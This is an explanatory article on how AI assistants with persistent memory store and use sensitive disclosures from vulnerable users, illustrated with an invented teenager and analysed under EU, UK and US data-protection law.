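# What an Assistant with Persistent Memory Should Keep or Forget About Vulnerable Users

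## How an assistant remembers a disclosure

Persistent memory is information about a user that an AI assistant keeps after a conversation ends and can use in later ones. Assistants such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini run on large language models, programs that generate text in response to the text they are given. Apart from what it learned in training, such a model retains nothing from one conversation to the next. If an assistant appears to remember an earlier conversation, software outside the model has stored some record of it and added that record to the model's input along with the new question.

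Memory saves a vegetarian from repeating their diet when they ask for recipes, but people also tell assistants about illness, sexuality, self-harm and trouble at home. These are sensitive disclosures, meaning things a user reveals that could harm someone if they reached the wrong place. Users seldom ask the assistant to save them. *When Disability Disclosure Travels* (Taheri, Carrington and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis of 2,050 memory entries from 80 ChatGPT users, which found that the system had created 96% of the entries without a request and that 35% of the users had health information in memory. Anyone who sets rules for a memory has to know where a disclosure can be stored, because a rule about one store doesn't change the others.

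### The stores

A saved memory is a short, separate note about the user, which the assistant writes on its own or at the user's request. ChatGPT has had saved memories since April 2024. OpenAI's *Dreaming* describes the original version, in which the assistant wrote notes only during a conversation and needed a strong cue, such as a request to remember a trip to Singapore in July. ChatGPT stores these notes separately from conversations, so deleting a conversation does not delete the notes that came from it, according to OpenAI's help page *Memory in ChatGPT*. Claude's current memory is similar. Claude writes short files sorted by topic while the user chats, and these files also remain after the chat is deleted, according to Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context*.

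A memory summary is a continually updated description of the user, drawn from past chats and other sources. ChatGPT builds its summary through a background process that OpenAI calls "dreaming", which reviews many conversations and revises the summary over time. For example, an entry about an upcoming trip to Singapore later becomes an entry about a past trip. The user can read and correct a summary page, but OpenAI describes that page as a high-level view that may omit details. The assistant can therefore have access to a fact that the page doesn't show.

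The companies have different rules for what goes into these stores. Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it* lists health, race, religious beliefs, politics and gender identity among the topics Claude leaves out of memory unless the user switches them on. Claude never saves government identity numbers, criminal history or immigration status, even on request. Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026) states that when memory is on, Gemini may by default use sensitive information from chats to personalise its answers.

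Besides notes and summaries, an assistant can have a chat history, the stored transcripts of past conversations. Every ordinary conversation is added to it automatically. A background process can summarize the history, or the assistant can search it when a question calls for that. On paid plans, Claude searches it through retrieval-augmented generation, which finds relevant passages and adds them to the model's input. Temporary chats (which Anthropic calls "incognito") stay out of memory, though saving one in ChatGPT turns it into an ordinary chat.

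An assistant can learn about users from files and connected apps without being told anything in a chat. ChatGPT can draw on documents in the user's Library and on Gmail, if the user has connected it. Google lets eligible adults connect Gmail, Calendar, Drive, Photos, search history and YouTube history to Gemini. The assistant can then learn about a clinic appointment from a reminder, even if the user never mentioned it. Disconnecting the app stops future access, but a past chat that used the reminder still contains it.

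OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) introduced safety summaries, which are short, time-limited notes about earlier signs of serious danger, kept apart from ordinary memory. A model trained for safety reasoning writes them, and ChatGPT consults them only when a later conversation raises a serious safety concern. They currently cover suicide, self-harm and harm to others. The announcement does not specify how many days they last. Users who rely on the memory switch could easily miss that turning memory off does not stop this use of context.

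Deletion logs and training data are two more stores that users cannot see. OpenAI may keep logs of deleted saved memories for up to 30 days for safety and debugging. Once human reviewers have looked at a Gemini chat, Google keeps that copy for up to three years, disconnected from the account, even if the user deletes the original. Training data is the text a company uses to build later models. It can include conversations from personal ChatGPT accounts unless the user opts out, and even then, giving a thumbs-up or thumbs-down can add the whole conversation, according to OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*. OpenAI takes steps to reduce the personal information in these datasets, but whatever remains is used to adjust the model's numerical parameters, which contain no entry that a user can view or delete.

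### Save, retrieve, use

Two short formulas cover most of this machinery. They come from Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in Memory*, a study of attacks on assistants' memories. The first describes what happens to the store during a conversation:

M' = M ∪ W(U, M)

M is the existing store. U is the user's input, meaning a question and any attached document or web page. W is the writing step, which takes the new input and the existing store and produces new notes, or none. The sign ∪ adds the new notes to the old ones, and M' is the resulting store. In some products, the assistant's own model writes the notes by calling a memory tool. In others, a separate program monitors the conversation and selects what to record.

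The second formula describes an answer in a later conversation:

y = G(U', R(U', M'))

U' is the new input. R is the retrieval step, which selects notes from the store for the model to read. G is the language model, which generates the answer y from U' and the selected notes. Suppose a user mentions on Monday that she is vegetarian, and W adds a note. On Thursday she asks for a dinner menu, R selects the note, and G generates a menu without meat. On Friday she asks about a tax form. R should not select the note this time, but if it does, G should not use it.

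The first formula only adds notes. Real products also revise and delete them, so a complete description would need a step that removes notes. That step matters for any information that later stops being true.

Storing, retrieving and using a disclosure are separate choices, and any one of them can go wrong while the others go right. One of the twelve disabled adults whom Taheri and colleagues interviewed had told an assistant all about their muscular dystrophy. When they later said they felt unwell, it suggested getting up and taking a walk. The assistant had failed either to retrieve the fact or to apply it, and the user could not tell which. When the same person asked Gemini about dinner with a friend, it told them the plan did not fit their diet. The saved fact was accurate, but Gemini was wrong to use it there. Controls can also act on a single step. ChatGPT's "Don't mention this again"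 option affects only use, because it reduces later references to a fact but leaves the original source in place.

An assistant can also use what it remembers when it carries out tasks. Claude's chats share one memory with Cowork, Anthropic's tool for handing Claude whole tasks, so a detail from a chat can affect a document that Claude drafts for the user's manager.

Some products skip the retrieval choice. Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *PersistBench*, a test of how models handle remembered facts, describe the memory store as a set of plain statements, {m₁, …, mₙ}. In the simplest design, which they attribute to many deployed systems, the software joins the whole set to the user's question q and gives the model the combined text:

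p = [M ‖ q]

Here p is the full prompt and ‖ means "followed by". In terms of the earlier formula, R returns everything. The model therefore receives the note about antidepressants even with a question about geometry, and must itself leave the note out of its answer. Their evidence includes system prompts (the hidden instructions placed ahead of a user's message) that outsiders had extracted from commercial assistants. Designs change quickly, though. Claude's older memory, which some Enterprise customers still have, adds its summary to every new conversation outside a project, while OpenAI now describes ChatGPT as looking for relevant context when that is likely to improve a response. Anyone judging a memory policy needs to find out which design the product uses, because a rule about retrieval has no effect in a product that retrieves everything.

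### Contextual integrity

Helen Nissenbaum, an information scientist at Cornell Tech, proposed contextual integrity, the view that privacy is kept when information flows according to the norms of the setting in which it was shared. A patient who describes symptoms to a doctor loses no privacy unless the doctor passes them on inappropriately, for example to the patient's employer. The same test can be applied to an assistant's memory, where secrecy is a poor test of privacy because the user told the assistant on purpose.

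Nissenbaum (2019), in *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain*, describes any such flow by five parameters:

- the subject, whom the information is about;
- the sender;
- the recipient;
- the type of information;
- the condition of transmission (her term is "transmission principle"), such as confidentiality.

All five parameters need values before anyone can compare an information flow with the norms. Nissenbaum's example is a video camera in a public place. The people it films could once see who was looking at them, and now they cannot. The condition of transmission has therefore changed, even though, as the camera's defenders point out, any passer-by could already see those people.

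*Privacy in Context*, an online glossary by Nissenbaum and Shvartzshnaider, turns the theory into a procedure. The analyst names the setting, describes the flow by its five parameters, and checks it against the norms that apply. If the flow conforms, the analysis ends. If it breaks a norm, or if no norm covers it, the analyst has to weigh the effects on the people concerned, principles such as autonomy and fairness, and the purposes of the setting. There is probably often no norm that covers an assistant with memory. People have long-standing expectations about what doctors, teachers and friends may repeat, but not about what a machine may do when it listens as a friend would and keeps records as a company would.

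The interviews by Taheri and colleagues show that memory changes the condition of transmission. A remark made once, for one purpose, became available in all later conversations, although its subject, sender and type of information stayed the same. The interviews also show that a disclosure has two recipients, the assistant and the company that stores the chats. Six participants thought mainly of the assistant, which they saw as non-judgmental, and found it easier to tell than people. Three thought mainly of the company, and told the assistant less than they would tell a person they trusted. The study had only twelve participants, all of them adults and many of them experienced with technology, so it can establish that both attitudes exist but not how common either is.

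Even the sender can be hard to identify. One blind participant could not recall telling ChatGPT about their blindness and believed it had inferred this from uploaded material. Nissenbaum writes that the crucial question for inferences of this kind is whether the norms that govern the original details are also sufficient for what someone infers from them. A user may be willing to share a document but still object to what the assistant concludes from it.

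### Who counts as a vulnerable user

A vulnerable user is someone who stands to lose more than most from a wrong answer or a leaked fact, because of age, illness, crisis or dependence on others. People move in and out of this category as their situation changes. For example, a healthy adult can become vulnerable the night someone close to them dies.

The same leak harms such a person more, partly because of how others react. A participant with low vision told Taheri and colleagues about rideshare drivers who cancelled after learning that the passenger was blind. A sighted passenger has no such fact to leak. Another participant, who had written their disability into an assistant's instructions, was quickly rejected for an internship at the company behind one of their assistants and wondered whether someone there had looked at their history. Nothing indicates that anyone had, but the suspicion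 itself is a burden that most applicants never face.

Vulnerable people are also less able to avoid disclosing information or to escape the consequences. One blind participant, who tells assistants as little as possible, said this caution was possible because of a sighted spouse, a paid visual interpreter and decades of other strategies. Someone without those supports may have to share more to get help. Similarly, a teenager who depends on their parents still has to live with them if they react badly to a disclosure.

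Seven of the twelve participants welcomed memory because it spared them from explaining their bodies again and again. A policy of saving nothing sensitive would protect them from leaks, but they would have to go back to repeating those explanations.

### Maya's five facts

Maya is an invented user, 16 years old, whose ChatGPT account is a linked account: a minor's account connected to a parent's, which gives the parent some controls and alerts. Her parents cannot read her conversations through it. By default, according to OpenAI's *Managing parental controls in ChatGPT*, the use of saved memories is on for such accounts in most places where it is available, and so is the use of conversations to improve OpenAI's models. Over several evenings of homework and talk, Maya tells the assistant that she

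- takes medication for depression;
- is bisexual and has not told her parents;
- cut herself last spring;
- has a brother in rehab;
- likes diagrams.

All five facts enter the chat history when she sends them. They could then become training data, unless her parent has turned that setting off. ChatGPT could also include any of them in a saved memory or in its summary. Beyond that, the five facts are handled differently.

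The student's preference for diagrams is the simplest case. A note that she learns best from pictures would help with almost any homework question and embarrass nobody.

The assistant could receive the name of Maya's medication twice, once from what she typed and again from her health data. ChatGPT's Health feature, which is on by default for eligible linked teens, lets her connect outside sources of that data, and one of them might include a medication list. The drug's name alone might be enough for the assistant to infer her depression.

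Maya's second disclosure came with a condition, which a note reading "Maya is bisexual" would omit. Her parents can't read her chats through the linked account, but anyone who picks up her unlocked phone can ask ChatGPT what it remembers about her.

Maya's disclosure about cutting could spread further than her others. It might enter a safety summary as well as ordinary memory. If trained reviewers at OpenAI judged that it pointed to a serious self-harm concern, her parent could receive an alert that briefly described the type of concern but included no transcript. The alert would then be in the parent's email or texts, which Maya's settings don't control. OpenAI reserves safety summaries and parental alerts for serious cases, so a passing mention of an episode from last spring might trigger neither.

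Maya's brother is a third party, meaning someone other than the user whom the user mentions. The disclosure is about him, but he may not know that Maya made it. The assistant could store the fact in a note about Maya's family, or it could attribute it to the wrong person. Taheri and colleagues interviewed a participant who did research for clients and found that the assistant had begun to treat the clients' details as the participant's own, including organisations where the participant had never worked. The same error could lead the assistant to record the brother's stay in rehab as Maya's.

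If an adult told Claude the same five things under its default settings, the stored record would be different. Claude would probably remember the diagrams and leave out the medication. Anthropic's list of excluded topics does not name sexual orientation or self-harm, but its phrase "other similar areas" presumably covers sexual orientation, and the exclusion of health presumably covers self-harm. It is less clear whether Claude would remember the detail about the brother, because the list refers to the user's own health and Claude by default remembers the people in a user's life. The transcript would still contain all five facts, and on a paid plan Claude could find them by searching it.

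## What data-protection law requires for children and sensitive data

Data-protection law sets minimum requirements for how a company handles Maya's five facts, and these depend on where she lives and how old she is. The European Union has one general law, with extra rules for children and for sensitive facts. The United Kingdom has its own version of that law and a code of practice for services that children use. The United States has a federal law for children under 13 and leaves most of the rest to the states.

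### General duties in the European Union

The European Union's *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016), or GDPR, applies to any company that offers services to people in the EU, wherever the company is based. Most of its duties fall on the controller, the organisation that decides why and how to use personal data. For ChatGPT's memory, that is OpenAI. The regulation does not bind Maya when she talks about her family, because it exempts purely personal and household activity. Recital 18 makes clear that companies that provide the means for such activity are not exempt. (Recitals are the explanatory paragraphs at the start of an EU law. Courts use them to interpret the articles, but they create no duties of their own.)

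Article 5 contains the principles that matter most for an assistant's memory. One is purpose limitation, which requires a controller to collect data for specified purposes and not later use them in a way that is incompatible with those purposes. Suppose Maya mentions her medication to ask whether it could explain why she is tired in class. If the assistant uses that fact a month later to soften its comments on her history essay, the purpose has changed. To decide whether a new purpose is compatible, the company has to consider the setting in which it collected the data, how sensitive they are and how the new use could affect the person. This is close to the contextual integrity test. A company could try to avoid the problem by naming "personalisation" as the purpose from the start, but a user could hardly tell from such a broad purpose what the assistant will keep.

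Data minimisation limits data to what the purpose requires, so it affects the wording of a note as well as its subject. If the assistant only needs to know that Maya works better in the afternoon, the note should not name the drug. Storage limitation allows the company to keep data in identifiable form only as long as the purpose requires. The GDPR sets no number of days, but under Recital 39 the controller should set time limits for deletion or periodic review. A memory that keeps every note until the user deletes it is hard to reconcile with that. Article 5 also requires accuracy, and a note about Maya's current medication becomes false when she stops taking it.

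Article 25 requires data protection by design and by default. By default, a company may process only the data needed for each specific purpose. This limits how much data it collects, how extensively it uses them, how long it stores them and who can access them. A setting that turns memory off is therefore not enough if the assistant collects too much before users find the setting.

Article 35 requires a company to carry out an impact assessment before it starts processing that is likely to put people at high risk. The requirement explicitly covers large-scale use of sensitive data, so a memory feature with millions of users who mention their illnesses almost certainly needs an assessment. The company has to describe the processing, explain why it is necessary and proportionate, assess the risks and set out measures to reduce them. If the risk would remain high despite those measures, the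 company must consult the regulator before launching the feature.

### Special category data

Special category data is the personal data that European law protects most strictly, including data on health and sexual orientation. Article 9 of the GDPR prohibits processing it unless one of ten exceptions applies, and few of them fit an assistant. The exception for health care requires a professional bound by secrecy. Another covers facts that a person has "manifestly made public", but telling an assistant something in a private chat does not make it public. The exception for protecting someone's vital interests applies only if the person the data describes is physically or legally unable to consent.

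That usually leaves explicit consent. Recital 32 says that silence, pre-ticked boxes and inactivity are not consent, so a memory setting that is already on when Maya arrives does not give the company consent to store information about her depression. Gemini's default use of sensitive information from chats would be lawful in the EU only if Google had obtained explicit consent at some other point, such as during set-up. A direct request to remember a medication is probably explicit enough if the company has already explained what its memory does, but a passing mention of the medication is not. Users must also be able to withdraw consent as easily as they gave it.

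On a strict reading, Article 9 applies as soon as Maya sends the message, because reading and storing it both count as processing. The company therefore needs an exception for the transcript as well as for any lasting note. Consent to have a message answered doesn't cover keeping a note about it, so a company that wants to do both has to ask for consent to each.

### Erasure and data from childhood

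Under Article 17 of the GDPR, people can have their data erased if, for example, the data are no longer needed for their original purpose or they withdraw the consent on which the processing relied. A separate ground covers data that an online service collected on the basis of a child's consent. According to Recital 65, a child may not have been fully aware of the risks, and the right continues into adulthood, so a 30-year-old could still ask for the deletion of what she typed at 16.

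The company normally has one month to respond and can extend this by two months for complex requests. It may refuse if it needs the data for a legal claim or to meet a legal obligation, and a court order to preserve chats can be grounds for refusal.

The duty covers every store that holds the fact. *FORGETMENOT* (Jarin, Le and Markopoulou, 2026) audited the memories of ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Claude and Replika in June and July 2026, using invented users with distinctive details. After deletion, all five assistants still revealed some of those details, including facts about health and self-harm. The memory that users could see also contained, on average, about 20% fewer personal attributes than the assistants had stored. The right of access in Article 15 entitles people to a copy of the personal data a company is processing, whether or not a settings page displays them. The audit did not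 assess whether any company had broken the law, but a regulator could reasonably start from results like these.

### Facts that a memory reveals indirectly

Maya told the assistant that she is bisexual. If she had only mentioned an ex-boyfriend and a current girlfriend, the assistant could have inferred this. The Court of Justice of the EU considered this kind of inference in *Vyriausioji tarnybinės etikos komisija* (C-184/20, 2022).

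The case came from Lithuania, where an anti-corruption law required the heads of publicly funded establishments to declare their private interests. An ethics commission published most of each declaration online, including the name of any spouse or partner. The declarations did not state anyone's sexual orientation, but a reader could often deduce it from the partner's name. A Lithuanian court asked whether publishing such data counted as processing special category data.

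The Court of Justice of the EU concluded that data liable to disclose sexual orientation indirectly are special category data under Article 9 of the GDPR. The wording had left this unclear, because Article 9 covers data "revealing" political opinions or ethnic origin but data "concerning" health or sexual orientation. "Concerning" could suggest a more direct link, which would exclude a partner's name. The Court rejected that reading because the GDPR's own definition of health data uses the word "reveal", and because a narrow reading would undermine the high level of protection the law is meant to provide.

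A note that reads "Maya's girlfriend is called Lena" is very close to the Lithuanian case. If the assistant infers and stores "Maya is bisexual", that note is plainly covered, even if the inference is wrong. In a 2023 judgment about Meta, the Court held that the protection does not depend on whether the revealed information is correct. In *Lindenapotheke* (2024), it treated online orders for pharmacy-only medicines as health data, although the buyer might have ordered them for someone else. A note naming Maya's antidepressant is stronger evidence about her health than such an order, because it identifies her as the person taking the medicine.

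The 2022 ruling concerned publication on the open internet, but the Court's reasoning was about the kind of data, not the size of the audience. This weakens the argument that a company's private memory is different. A better objection is that almost anything, such as a reading list or a change in sleeping hours, can hint at health or sexuality if someone looks hard enough. The Court has not said how likely a deduction must be for the data to count as sensitive. Until it does, a company should at least treat a note as sensitive when an ordinary reader would deduce something about health or sexuality from it. A filter that only searches for words like "bisexual" or "depression" would miss many of these notes.

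In 2025 the European Commission considered a change that would have removed much of the ruling's force. According to Mondaq's *EU Digital Omnibus proposals to reform data and AI laws*, a leaked draft of the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital law, would have limited special category data to data that directly reveal a trait. The Commission dropped the idea before it published the package in November, Brandstätter (2025) reported in *Simplifying of EU privacy rules leaves sensitive data definition untouched*.

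On October 21, 2026, the member states agreed on their negotiating position on the Digital Omnibus (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* reports that the position would keep the current definition of personal data. The member states must still negotiate with the European Parliament and the Commission, so as of December 2026 the GDPR's existing text and the Court's reading of it still apply.

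### The Replika decision

Italy's data-protection authority has fined Luka, the American company that makes Replika, a chatbot in which people confide. Users create a virtual companion that can act as a friend, therapist or romantic partner. The authority opened the case on its own initiative after press reports, and in February 2023 it ordered Luka to block the app in Italy. The EDPB's *AI*, a notice from the board of European data-protection regulators, summarises the authority's decision of April 10, 2025.

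The authority found that until then Luka had failed to identify a legal basis for its processing. Luka's privacy policy mentioned contract, consent and legal authorisation without specifying which one applied to which activity, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Data Protection Authority fined Replika chatbot provider Luka EUR 5 million*. Luka said minors could not use Replika, yet it had no age checks at registration or during use, and the checks it added later were still deficient. It also breached requirements on data minimisation and protection by design. The authority fined Luka €5 million, ordered it to comply with the regulation, and reserved the right to examine the AI system's legal bases in a separate case.

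Regulators do not appear to have published a decision or guidance specifically on chatbot memory in 2026, so companies have to work from the general rules. The Replika decision did not concern memory as such, but it is a clear warning that a company has to name a legal basis for each thing it does with what a user discloses. Citing "consent, contract or law" in a privacy policy is not enough. Stating that children may not use the product also does not replace checking whether they do.

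### The United Kingdom

The UK kept the GDPR when it left the EU and has amended it since, so most of the duties above also apply in England. C-184/20 has less weight there. Panopticon's *Lawful processing conditions and special category data in the CJEU* (2022) notes that the ruling came after Brexit, so British courts may take it into account but need not follow it. The UK regulator's guidance on inferences is somewhat narrower. It treats an inference as special category data if the company can draw it with reasonable certainty, or if the company treats someone differently because of it, even if it is only a guess.

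The Children's Code, officially the Age Appropriate Design Code, applies to online services that people under 18 are likely to use, even if the services are intended for adults. Its fifteen standards start from the best interests of the child. Settings must be highly private and profiling must be off by default, unless the company can show a compelling reason to do otherwise. Profiling means using automated processing to evaluate things such as a person's health, interests or behaviour. A memory summary that describes Maya's moods and habits probably qualifies. A company that turns on such summaries by default for 16-year-olds would have to explain why that is better for them than asking first.

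Breaking the Code is not an offence in itself, but the regulator and the courts must take it into account when they decide whether a company has broken data-protection law. The Code exempts services that specifically offer counselling to children, but this exemption does not extend to a general assistant that a child happens to confide in.

The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 added part of this approach to Article 25 of the UK GDPR. A company designing a service that children are likely to use must now consider how best to protect and support them. It must also consider that children may understand the risks less well than adults, and that their needs change with age. A single setting for everyone from 13 to 17 would be hard to reconcile with that last requirement. Parliament passed the Act in June 2025, and most of its changes to data-protection law took effect in February 2026.

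### The United States

The Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA) requires companies to get a parent's verifiable consent before collecting the data of a child under 13. It applies to services aimed at children under 13 and to companies that actually know a user is under 13. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection agency, enforces COPPA through a rule it amended in 2025. Companies had until April 22, 2026 to comply, according to Davis Polk's *FTC prioritizes COPPA enforcement*.

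Fenwick's *What the Amended COPPA Rule Means for Data Retention Practices* explains that a company needs a written retention policy that gives the purpose of keeping children's data, the business need and a specific timeframe. The company must include the policy in its privacy notice, not just link to it. For the first time, the rule also explicitly bans keeping children's data indefinitely, as PYMNTS reported. It sets no maximum period, according to The Toy Association's *Updated COPPA Rule Requirements Take Effect April 22*. A company could keep an assistant's memories of a child for six months or three years if it can justify the choice, but "until the user deletes it" would not count as a specific timeframe.

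Many assistants require users to be at least 13, so their makers may assume that COPPA does not apply to them. Memory makes that assumption riskier, because a saved memory reading "user is in fifth grade" would be evidence against a company that claimed not to know the user was a child. On February 25, 2026, the FTC announced that it would limit enforcement against companies that collect children's data without first asking a parent, if they collect it to verify age. Davis Polk notes that a company benefits only if it complies with the COPPA rule in every other respect. Saving the birth date from an age check in the assistant's memory would be a use other than age verification.

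COPPA stops applying when a child turns 13. For users aged 13 to 17, the main federal protection is the FTC's general power to act against unfair or deceptive practices, such as a company promising to delete memories and then keeping them. The federal health-privacy law, HIPAA, seldom protects symptoms that someone describes to a chatbot, because it binds health providers, insurers and their contractors.

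State health-data laws fill some of this gap. Washington's My Health My Data Act covers information about a person's past, present or future physical or mental health, including what an algorithm infers from other data. Its coverage of inferred data resembles the ruling in C-184/20. A company needs consent to collect such data unless the data is necessary to provide a service the person asked for. Nevada has a similar law.

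OpenAI's *Health Privacy Notice* (2026), updated on November 19, states that some information in ChatGPT's Health feature may fall under both laws. If memory is on, conversations that use connected health accounts can create memories for later chats. OpenAI does not train its main models on data from those accounts, but it may train them on conversations that refer to the accounts, depending on the user's settings. A lab result that is excluded from training as account data can therefore be included if the user discusses it in a chat.

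New York and California also have laws on companion chatbots. New York's law defines an AI companion as a system that retains information from earlier sessions to personalise the interaction, asks unprompted questions about emotions and keeps up a dialogue on personal matters. Operators must have a protocol for detecting signs of suicidal thoughts or self-harm and referring users to crisis services. California's law, in force since January 2026, covers chatbots that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over many interactions. It also requires a suicide-prevention protocol, with extra safeguards for users the operator knows to be minors. Neither law lists what a chatbot may remember, but adding memory to a product can help bring it under them, so a company should check whether they apply before it launches the feature.

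Texas's general privacy statute, the Texas Data Privacy and Security Act, requires companies to get consent before processing sensitive data, which include data revealing a mental or physical health diagnosis or a person's sexuality. Accepting general terms of use does not count as consent. Texans can also have their data corrected or deleted, and the state attorney general enforces the law. The act's rules for children cover only those under 13, as COPPA's do. Another Texas law, the SCOPE Act, protects everyone under 18, but it applies to services where users interact socially with one another, which probably excludes a private conversation with an assistant.

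### Whether a teenager can give explicit consent

Explicit consent is the usual way to store a sensitive fact lawfully in Europe, so it matters whether someone Maya's age can give it. Article 8 of the GDPR lets children consent to an online service's use of their data without a parent from age 16, though countries may lower this to as little as 13. Germany has kept 16 and the UK has chosen 13. But Article 8 refers only to ordinary consent under Article 6, and Article 9, which requires explicit consent for data about health and sexuality, mentions no age.

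One reading is that the same ages apply to explicit consent. Explicit consent is a stricter form of ordinary consent, and it would be odd if a child who needed a parent's permission for a music app could agree alone to a record of their sexual orientation. This reading gives companies a clear rule. But it would also let a 13-year-old in England lift the ban on processing their health data with one tap, although Recital 38 calls for special protection when companies build profiles of children.

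On the other reading, because Article 9 sets no age for consent, a child can consent if they understand what the company will store and what might follow from it. English medical law has a similar test for patients under 16. This reading fits the requirement that consent be informed, and it would help a 15-year-old who has good reasons not to involve a parent. But a company with millions of young users cannot interview each of them, and the same child might be able to consent to the storage of a food allergy but not of a suicide attempt.

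For Maya, the two readings lead to mostly the same result. At 16 she is old enough to consent in both countries, and most people her age can understand a plain explanation. The readings differ for a 14-year-old in Germany, who would need a parent's authorisation under the first but might not under the second. A company would be safer meeting both tests. It should obtain a parent's authorisation below the national age, and above that age it should still ask the teenager in words they can follow. The request should name the fact and how long the assistant would keep it, and the assistant should work just as well if the teenager says no.

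Asking a parent for consent can also expose the child. If the assistant asks Maya's mother for permission to store data on sexual orientation right after Maya has talked about it, the request reveals what they discussed. A company that relies on parental authorisation therefore has to obtain it in general terms when the parent sets up the account, before there is anything to reveal. Recital 38 addresses this problem only for preventive and counselling services offered directly to a child, which should not need a parent's consent. A general assistant is probably not such a service, even if teenagers often use it as one.

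Texas law is less clear. The state's privacy act has special rules only for children under 13, so a company would ask Maya herself for consent, as it would ask an adult. But she is 16, and Texas law generally lets minors withdraw from contracts, so it is uncertain whether her consent would hold up if she later challenged it.

### What rights her brother has

A note that Maya's brother was in rehab is personal data about him as well as Maya. The GDPR covers him even if the note calls him only "Maya's brother", because someone who knows the family could reasonably identify him. The note also reveals information about his health, so Article 9 applies. Maya can give explicit consent for herself but not for her brother, and he hasn't given his.

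A company that stores Maya's transcript can fairly compare itself to an email provider, because it merely stores what she chose to write. The comparison is weaker for a saved memory, because the company's software usually selects the fact without a request, words the note and determines when to use it. Through that software, the company is deciding why and how to use the data, so it is acting as a controller. On a strict reading, it therefore has no exception that would let it keep a separate note about the brother's rehab.

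The brother also has rights, though they are hard to use. Article 14 requires a company that gets a person's data from someone else to inform that person within a month, unless this is impossible, takes disproportionate effort or would seriously impair the purpose of the processing. OpenAI would have to find him first, and contacting him would expose Maya's conversation. A company could reasonably rely on an exception here, but it would still have to protect his interests in other ways.

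If Maya's brother learned of the note, he could request a copy under Article 15. The copy must not harm others' rights, so the company could withhold Maya's words or her disclosures about herself. Where the company relies on its legitimate interests, he could object under Article 21, and it would have to stop unless it had compelling grounds. He could also request erasure under Article 17. His case is strong for a saved memory about him but weaker for the original chat, where Maya's freedom to talk about her family also counts. Before acting on any of these requests, the company may ask him to prove his identity, and it would then have to link him to a note that may identify him only as "brother".

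The simplest solution is to store less about him. In C-184/20, the Court of Justice of the EU thought the Lithuanian register could have served its purpose by referring to "a spouse" or "a partner" without a name. An assistant could likewise remember that things are difficult at home but leave out the brother, the rehab and the reason. It could still be considerate when Maya asks for help with an essay about families.

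His position in England is similar. An explicit rule there lets a company answering an access request withhold information about another person unless that person agrees or disclosure is reasonable. In Texas, the right to deletion covers data a company obtained about a consumer as well as data the consumer provided, so a brother who lived there could use it too.

### Maya's facts in Germany, England and Texas

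The table shows how these rules apply to saved memories about Maya at 16. She is too old for COPPA to cover her in Texas, and old enough to consent for herself to ordinary data use in both European countries.

| Fact | Germany | England | Texas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes medication for depression | Health data; explicit consent | Health data; explicit consent and private defaults | Reveals a diagnosis; consent |
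| Is bisexual | Special category data, even if inferred; explicit consent | Special category data, at least if reasonably certain; explicit consent and private defaults | Reveals sexuality; consent |
| Cut herself last spring | Health data; explicit consent, with a narrow exception for emergencies | Health data; explicit consent or a safeguarding exception | Possibly not sensitive data, because it is not a diagnosis |
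| Has a brother in rehab | His health data; Maya cannot consent for him | His health data; Maya cannot consent for him | Probably reveals his diagnosis; his consent |
| Likes diagrams | Ordinary data; general duties | Ordinary data; general duties and private defaults | Ordinary data; limited to what the disclosed purpose needs |

The laws differ most on self-harm. Recital 35 of the GDPR counts information about past, current or future mental health as health data, so in Germany this covers Maya's episode last spring. The vital-interests exception probably would not cover a note about the episode, since Maya can consent and may be in no danger now. It might cover an acute crisis in which she could not consent. ChatGPT's safety summaries continue to work when a user turns memory off, so in Germany OpenAI needs an exception for them that does not depend on the memory setting. It is unclear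 which exception would fit a teenager who can consent but has not been asked.

English law is clearer. The Data Protection Act 2018 lets a company use health data without consent if doing so is necessary to protect someone under 18 from physical, mental or emotional harm, there is a substantial public interest, and asking for consent would be unreasonable or would defeat the purpose. The 2025 Act also made safeguarding a recognised legitimate interest, so a company that relies on it as its Article 6 basis no longer has to weigh it against the young person's interests. These provisions could support keeping a short safety note after a serious warning sign, but they would not support keeping the episode in ordinary memory so that the assistant could refer to it while planning Maya's revision timetable.

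In Texas, the same episode of self-harm might get less protection than Maya's medication, because the drug reveals a diagnosis and the cutting doesn't unless the assistant infers one. A company that followed only the wording of the Texas statute could ask Maya before saving the name of her medication, yet save the fact that she had hurt herself without asking.

In Germany and England, the company needs a legal basis even for the note about diagrams, must tell Maya about the memory in language she can understand, and must correct or delete the note where the law gives her that right. It doesn't need explicit consent, though, and its legitimate interest in giving better homework help would probably be enough. English law adds the Code's private defaults, so the company would need a good reason to switch on even this kind of memory before Maya asked for it.

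## Deciding what to save

A save decision determines whether a disclosure enters memory, in what wording and for how long. It does not affect the transcript in the chat history. But the assistant may read a saved note during an unrelated conversation, and the note is much easier for a person to read than a transcript. *What does ChatGPT remember about you?* (Garimella, 2026) points out that anyone who wanted a quick picture of a person's life would choose the memory file over the full history.

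### What ChatGPT has saved

*The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) is the analysis of 2,050 ChatGPT memories that Taheri and colleagues cite. The 80 participants, mostly in the United States and Europe, obtained their data from OpenAI and donated it to the researchers. The files record each time ChatGPT used its memory tool, so the team could match each memory with the message that led to it.

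The finding that ChatGPT wrote 96% of memories without a request comes from a keyword search. Only 84 of the messages contained a phrase such as "remember", "note that" or "save", and the researchers concluded that ChatGPT had written the other memories on its own. The search phrases they list are all in English, but 30 of the 65 people with memories wrote mainly in other languages, so the search may have missed some requests. This probably doesn't change the overall picture, because Garimella used a language model instead of keywords and found signs of a request in only 0.6% of a larger set.

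Dash and colleagues had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, classify the memories using the GDPR's definitions. It labelled 28% of the memories as containing personal data and 7% as containing special category data, most often about health. The 35% of participants with health information in memory seems to be a percentage of only the 65 people who had any memories, or about 23 people. These figures are rough because the model's labels matched the researchers' own only 74% of the time in a sample of 100 memories.

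Legal categories leave out much of what people might not want repeated. About half of the memories (52%) described what users wanted, felt or believed. One recorded that a user sometimes felt lonely despite having friends and family.

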